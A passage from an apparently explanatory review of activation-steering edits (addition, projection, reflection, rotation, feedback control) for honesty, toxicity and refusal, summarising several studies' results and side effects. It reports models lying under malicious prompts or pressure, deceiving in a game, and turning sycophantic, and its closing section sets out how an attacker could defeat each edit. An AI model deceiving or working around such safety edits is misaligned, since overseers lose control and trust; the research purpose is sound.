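The target t lies α standard deviations beyond the honest mean. The mirror is a gated β edit with zero point m and β = 2α, so α = 1 gives a true reflection. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used α = 4, or β = 8, which moves a dishonest activation across the boundary to seven times its original distance from it. They set the target 36 standard deviations beyond the honest mean. Those standard deviations are for averages over whole responses, which vary less than single tokens, but both gated edits still moved activations much farther than you would expect from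 the geometry alone.

| System prompt and edit | Llama: honesty / coherence | Qwen: honesty / coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no edit | 93 / 95 | 94 / 95 |
| Malicious, no edit | 24 / 94 | 31 / 94 |
| Malicious, fixed addition | 75 / 89 | 80 / 93 |
| Malicious, shift to a target | 77 / 87 | 66 / 92 |
| Malicious, mirror | 62 / 89 | 54 / 93 |

All three edits made the models much more honest, but none worked as well as an honest system prompt. The mirror had the weakest effect in both models. Herbster and colleagues chose the layers and strengths from the same sweep that produced these scores, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. However, both gated edits used the highest strength in their range, so they might have scored higher if the range had extended further.

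These results come from editing every token, including those in the prompt. When the researchers edited only the tokens that Llama generated, honesty reached 38 with the fixed addition and 42 with either gated edit. Much of the effect therefore depended on changing how the model processed the malicious instructions. These edits may help less when the dishonesty doesn't come from the prompt.

The edits also differed in what they cost. Llama's accuracy on MMLU was 82.2% without an edit.

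| Edit | MMLU when steering for honesty | MMLU when steering for compassion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | about 69% | about 75% |
| Shift to a target | 65.8% | 78.3% |
| Mirror | 78.9% | 82.1% |

The gate didn't protect Llama from the target shift, because many activations from ordinary text lie near or below the honesty boundary. The gate classifies them as dishonest, so the target shift moves them to the target. The mirror instead moves them in proportion to their distance from the boundary. For example, if the boundary m is 0 and the target is 40, an activation at −1 moves by 41 under the target shift and by 8 under the mirror at α = 4. In Qwen, the target shift caused a drop of at most about 0.6 points when steering for honesty.

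The mirror did less damage in Llama but also raised honesty less, so the table doesn't show that it would do less damage for the same gain in honesty. It did better on other behaviors. When a malicious prompt told Qwen to be abusive, the mirror raised a non-toxicity score from 20.8 to 93.3, while the fixed addition raised it to 86.0. In Llama the fixed addition did slightly better, at 85.0 against 79.0.

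Herbster and colleagues also tested the edits from that toxicity test on general instructions, comparing answers from Llama with and without each edit. A win rate of 50% means no loss of quality. Answers with the fixed addition won only 6% of the time at α = 3, the strength used against toxicity, while those with the gated edits won between 44% and 53% of the time at every strength. The win rates and toxicity scores come from different layers, so they don't give an exact trade-off, but the difference in side effects is large.

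Adding the same vector to every token also made replies more repetitive in long conversations. When the researchers steered Llama toward compassion over ten turns, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% with the fixed addition. It rose less with the target shift and stayed stable with the mirror.

### Other kinds of dishonesty

Herbster and colleagues then applied the same honesty direction to MASK, a benchmark that tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure.

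| Edit | Llama, honest answers | Qwen, honest answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 63.2% |
| Fixed addition | 77.1% | 78.8% |
| Shift to a target | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Mirror | 75.5% | 76.0% |

The fixed addition transferred about as well as the gated edits, so there is little evidence here that the gates improved transfer, although they did change the side effects.

The honesty direction also worked after fine-tuning changed the model's weights. Fine-tuning on risky financial data made Llama misbehave on unrelated tasks and cut its MASK score from 56.3% to 46.2%. With the direction from the original model, the target shift raised the score to 79.4% and the mirror raised it to 74.6%. But the rate of misaligned answers in a broader test fell only from 40.7% to 24.2% with the target shift and 20.8% with the mirror.

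In another test, Llama models played a deception game in which two impostors lie to the rest of the crew. Steering the impostors toward honesty raised the crew's win rate from 49% to 95% with the target shift and to 80% with the mirror. Herbster and colleagues attribute the increase to honesty because, they say, these edits cause no measurable loss of capability. But the target shift had lowered Llama's MMLU score by 16 points, and a less capable impostor would also lose more often, so the mirror's result is better evidence of an effect on honesty.

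None of these experiments included a rotation. Householder pseudo-rotation and Spherical Steering both improved scores on TruthfulQA, but they used different models, directions and layers, so their gains can't be ranked against the results above.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Steering can improve the average score and still backfire on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured this for contrastive activation addition on 40 multiple-choice datasets. For each question, they calculated the model's score for the answer showing the target behavior minus its score for the other answer. They repeated this at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line to the results. A negative slope means steering had the opposite of its intended effect on that question.

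In several datasets, almost half of the inputs had negative slopes. The average can still be positive. If 60% of inputs gain 2 points and 40% lose 1, the average gain is 0.8 points.

Some of the variation came from which letter labeled the desired answer. In some datasets, steering worked better when it was "A", and in others when it was "B", even though the training examples used both letters equally often.

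Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Datasets that were easier to steer under the original prompts were generally easier to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 in Llama 2 7B Chat and 0.69 in Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. On average, though, steering was weaker under the new prompts. Vectors also tended to transfer less well when the unedited model behaved differently under the two sets of prompts. This is a problem for safety because an edit matters most when a prompt makes the model behave unusually.

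In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) found similar results on 36 datasets with Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering shifted the model's behavior the wrong way on about a third of all inputs (3% to 50%, depending on the dataset). Changing the format of the training prompts produced quite different vectors, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but no format was clearly more reliable. Steering was more reliable when the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions, and when the two classes were well separated along the average difference.

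Both studies tested only addition, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their findings apply to edits that use projection matrices. Also, a lower score for the desired answer doesn't always change which answer the model picks.

The geometry suggests that overlapping classes would be a bigger problem for reflection than for addition. Addition moves every activation the same way along s, so if the output moves the wrong way, it is because of how later layers respond. Reflection can itself move an activation the wrong way. Suppose the two classes are normally distributed with means two standard deviations apart, and the hyperplane lies halfway between them. About 16% of the activations with the unwanted behavior are already on the wanted side, and reflection moves them to the unwanted side. A gate that reflects only activations on the unwanted side would leave those 16% alone, but it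 would also edit 16% of the activations without the unwanted behavior.

*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) calls a steering failure "understeering" if the response lacks the intended concept and "oversteering" if the response no longer addresses the prompt coherently. Outcomes in that study depended on the method, model, prompt, concept and steering strength. A setting that avoids both failures on one set of prompts may therefore fail on another.

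*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* proposes a way to predict how steerable a concept is without any training. It uses the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to an earlier layer's activations to see which tokens they already make likely. Across five models, the resulting measure had a rank correlation of 0.86–0.91 with how steerable concepts actually were. But the method needs a target token for each concept, and honesty has no obvious one.

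### Side effects on other safety behaviors

The benchmark by Siu and colleagues, called SteeringControl before they renamed it *SteeringSafety*, measures what happens to other safety behaviors when an edit targets one of them. It covers nine areas with 18 datasets. An edit's effectiveness is the share of the remaining gap to a perfect score that it closes, so raising a score from 0.80 to 0.85 counts as 0.25. Its entanglement is the root mean square change in the scores for everything else:

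Entanglement = √(average of (steered score − original score)²)

The table gives effectiveness divided by entanglement for Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, in that order. Higher is better, and a negative number means the edit made the target behavior worse.

| Edit | Reducing bias | Reducing hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| Projection | 5.22 / 5.61 / 6.88 | −0.66 / 0.30 / 0.49 |
| Affine projection | 2.00 / 4.19 / 2.15 | −0.96 / 0.33 / 1.20 |
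| Add the difference in means | −0.41 / 4.26 / −0.05 | 0.04 / 0.79 / 0.24 |
| Add a principal component, one layer | 1.77 / 2.13 / 5.31 | −0.79 / 1.76 / 0.58 |
| Add a principal component, several layers | 7.05 / 1.42 / 8.37 | −0.31 / 0.20 / 0.92 |

On bias, projection had the most consistent ratios. Adding a principal component at several layers did better in two models but had the lowest ratio in the third. On hallucination, no edit did well in all three models, and four of the five made Gemma's results worse.

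A weak edit can have a high ratio if it has few side effects. For example, an edit that closes 7% of the gap and changes other scores by one percentage point has a ratio of 7. Every bias edit closed less than 20% of the gap. The methods also edit different layers and tokens, so the table compares whole methods, not just the operations they use.

The largest side effects were on social behaviors, such as sycophancy and attempts to prolong a conversation, and on moral and political judgments. Reasoning scores changed by less than 2%, so checking only reasoning benchmarks would have missed most of the damage. Steering against hallucination shifted political views up to 25% to the right in some cases and up to 28% to the left in others. Edits that weakened refusal also changed most other safety behaviors and generally made the models more sycophantic.

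Siu and colleagues also tested a gate that applies an edit only if the prompt's activations are similar enough to a stored reference vector. The gate usually improved the balance between effectiveness and side effects, but it worked poorly for bias. Prompts about bias resemble ordinary prompts, so the gate often applied the edit when it shouldn't have. The honesty gate in Llama had a similar problem with ordinary text.

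The benchmark includes no reflections or rotations, and it measures sycophancy only as a side effect. Panickssery and colleagues steered sycophancy directly, but only by addition, and their vector slightly reduced the sycophancy it was meant to increase. There is still no comparison of all four operations on sycophancy.

### Behaviors with several directions

Anyone who edits along a single direction assumes that one direction is enough to control the behavior. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) used two edits to test this assumption in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. A set of directions is sufficient for a behavior if adding the directions produces it, and there is evidence that they are necessary if projecting them out suppresses it.

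To project out k directions at once, put them in the rows of a matrix V. If none of them is a combination of the others, the edit is

h → h − Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹Vh

With one unit vector, this is ordinary projection. Wang and colleagues call a behavior t-dimensionally steerable if the effectiveness of both edits increases with the number of directions up to t and then levels off.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tested up to five directions. One direction was enough to control refusals that come from safety training, as Arditi and colleagues had found earlier. But even five didn't reliably control refusals in general, including those where an instruction tells the model to decline harmless requests. Projection had little effect on these refusals in Llama and damaged the coherence of Qwen's output.

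A simple example shows how the two tests can disagree. Suppose a behavior depends on the components along two perpendicular directions, s₁ and s₂.

| When the behavior appears | Adding s₁ | Projecting out s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Either component is high | Produces the behavior | Fails if the s₂ component is high |
| Both components are high | Works only if the s₂ component is already high | Suppresses the behavior |

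Success with addition is therefore weak evidence that projection will work. General refusal in Llama resembles the first row. With one method of choosing directions, the effect of addition leveled off at about three directions, but projection remained ineffective.

Extra directions also affect addition and projection differently. Adding a fixed combination of five directions still adds one vector to every activation, so the extra directions only widen the search for a good vector. Projecting out five directions removes five components from each activation, along with any unrelated content they carry.

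Reflection and rotation can miss a second direction in the same way. Suppose the behavior appears when either component is above 1, and an activation has components (3, 3).

| Edit | New components | Behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Projection along s₁ | (0, 3) | Remains |
| Reflection along s₁ | (−3, 3) | Remains |
| Adding −6s₁ | (−3, 3) | Remains |
| 180° rotation in the plane of s₁ and an unrelated axis | (−3, 3) | Remains |
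| 180° rotation in the plane of s₁ and s₂ | (−3, −3) | Disappears |

Strengthening an edit along s₁ doesn't help, because the component along s₂ stays at 3. If the behavior depended on the sum of the two components instead, reflection along s₁ would bring that sum to zero. But the behavior would then have a single direction, halfway between s₁ and s₂, and the user's s₁ would be a poor estimate of it.

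Other directions can control whether a behavior reaches the output. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) reports that refusal also depends on a nearly perpendicular direction for the model's persona.

Wang and colleagues took their directions from clusters and main patterns of variation in activation differences. A trained subspace of the same size might do better, so their result doesn't prove that five dimensions are never enough. The result also covers only refusal in two small models. Researchers don't yet know how many directions honesty or sycophancy needs.

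### Correcting the strength with feedback

In *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, Nguyen and colleagues correct the gap between two classes that ordinary addition can leave in place. If r_k is the gap that remains between the class means at layer k, their method adds

u_k = K_p r_k + K_i(r_0 + … + r_{k−1}) + K_d(r_k − r_{k−1})

The first term corrects the current gap, the second grows while a gap persists, and the third reacts to how quickly the gap is changing. K_p, K_i and K_d set their respective strengths.

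In the earlier example, each edit halved the gap and each layer then added 1, so the gap settled at 2. The table starts from a gap of 4 and compares that edit (K_p = 0.5) with one that also uses the second term (K_i = 0.1).

| Layers passed | Gap with the first term only | Gap with the first two terms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 0.34 |
| 9 | 2.00 | −0.26 |

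The second term removes the lasting gap but overshoots before the gap settles at zero. The third term reduces the overshoot.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method on toxicity using 1,000 prompts that tend to draw toxic text. Each cell gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier labeled toxic, perplexity on Wikipedia text and MMLU accuracy.

| Edit | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
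| None | 4.17 / 13.98 / 53.1 | 5.80 / 9.06 / 65.3 |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1.20 / 14.60 / 51.7 | 1.82 / 9.40 / 64.3 |
| Mean shift re-estimated at each layer | 0.68 / 14.92 / 51.8 | 1.21 / 9.83 / 64.2 |
| The same, with all three feedback terms | 0.51 / 15.22 / 51.3 | 0.72 / 9.56 / 64.5 |

The method removed most of the toxic output with modest side effects. In Gemma, most of the improvement over contrastive activation addition came from re-estimating the shift at each layer, not from the extra feedback terms. Those terms changed the classifier's results by about as much as the results varied between runs, although two language-model judges also rated the full method higher.

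Feedback evens out the correction across layers but not across inputs, because the gap is an average over the training examples and every input receives the same vector at a given layer. If two inputs have gaps of 1 and 3, a correction of 2 overshoots the first and leaves a gap of 1 in the second. The method therefore doesn't solve the problem Tan and colleagues found, where the same vector helps some inputs and harms others.

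The toxicity test didn't include projection, reflection or rotation. MidSteer also reduced toxicity in one of two language models, but its tests used different models and measures, so they don't show which method works better.

### When someone tries to defeat the edit

Most of these experiments test ordinary changes, such as new questions or a different system prompt. An attacker can instead search for inputs that make an edit fail. An edit that fails on 3% of prompts may seem reliable in normal use, but someone who tries 100 unrelated prompts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one failure.

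The malicious system prompts in the honesty study fall in between. They tell the model to do the opposite of what the edit promotes, but nobody designed them with knowledge of the edit or revised them after seeing its effects.

Each operation has a different weakness that an attacker can exploit. Suppose unwanted behavior appears when the component along s is positive, and an attacker can change that component through the prompt. The gated reflection in the table acts only on positive components.

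| Component before the edit | Add −5s | Projection | Reflection | Gated reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 9 | 4 | 0 | −9 | −9 |
| −3 | −8 | 0 | 3 | −3 |

An attacker can overcome the addition by pushing the component above 5. Raising the component doesn't defeat reflection, but a prompt that makes it negative does, because reflection then makes it positive and produces the unwanted behavior. A 180° rotation has the same weakness. Projection always leaves the component at zero, and gated reflection never leaves it positive, so an attacker would have to produce the behavior through another direction or through later layers.

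The example assumes a perfectly estimated direction and a behavior that depends only on that direction. Real models often meet neither condition, so readers can't use the table to predict which edit would best withstand an attack. A fair test would give an attacker the same number of attempts against each edit and match the edits on direction, layers and effect on ordinary prompts. None of the comparisons of honesty, toxicity or side effects above includes such a test.
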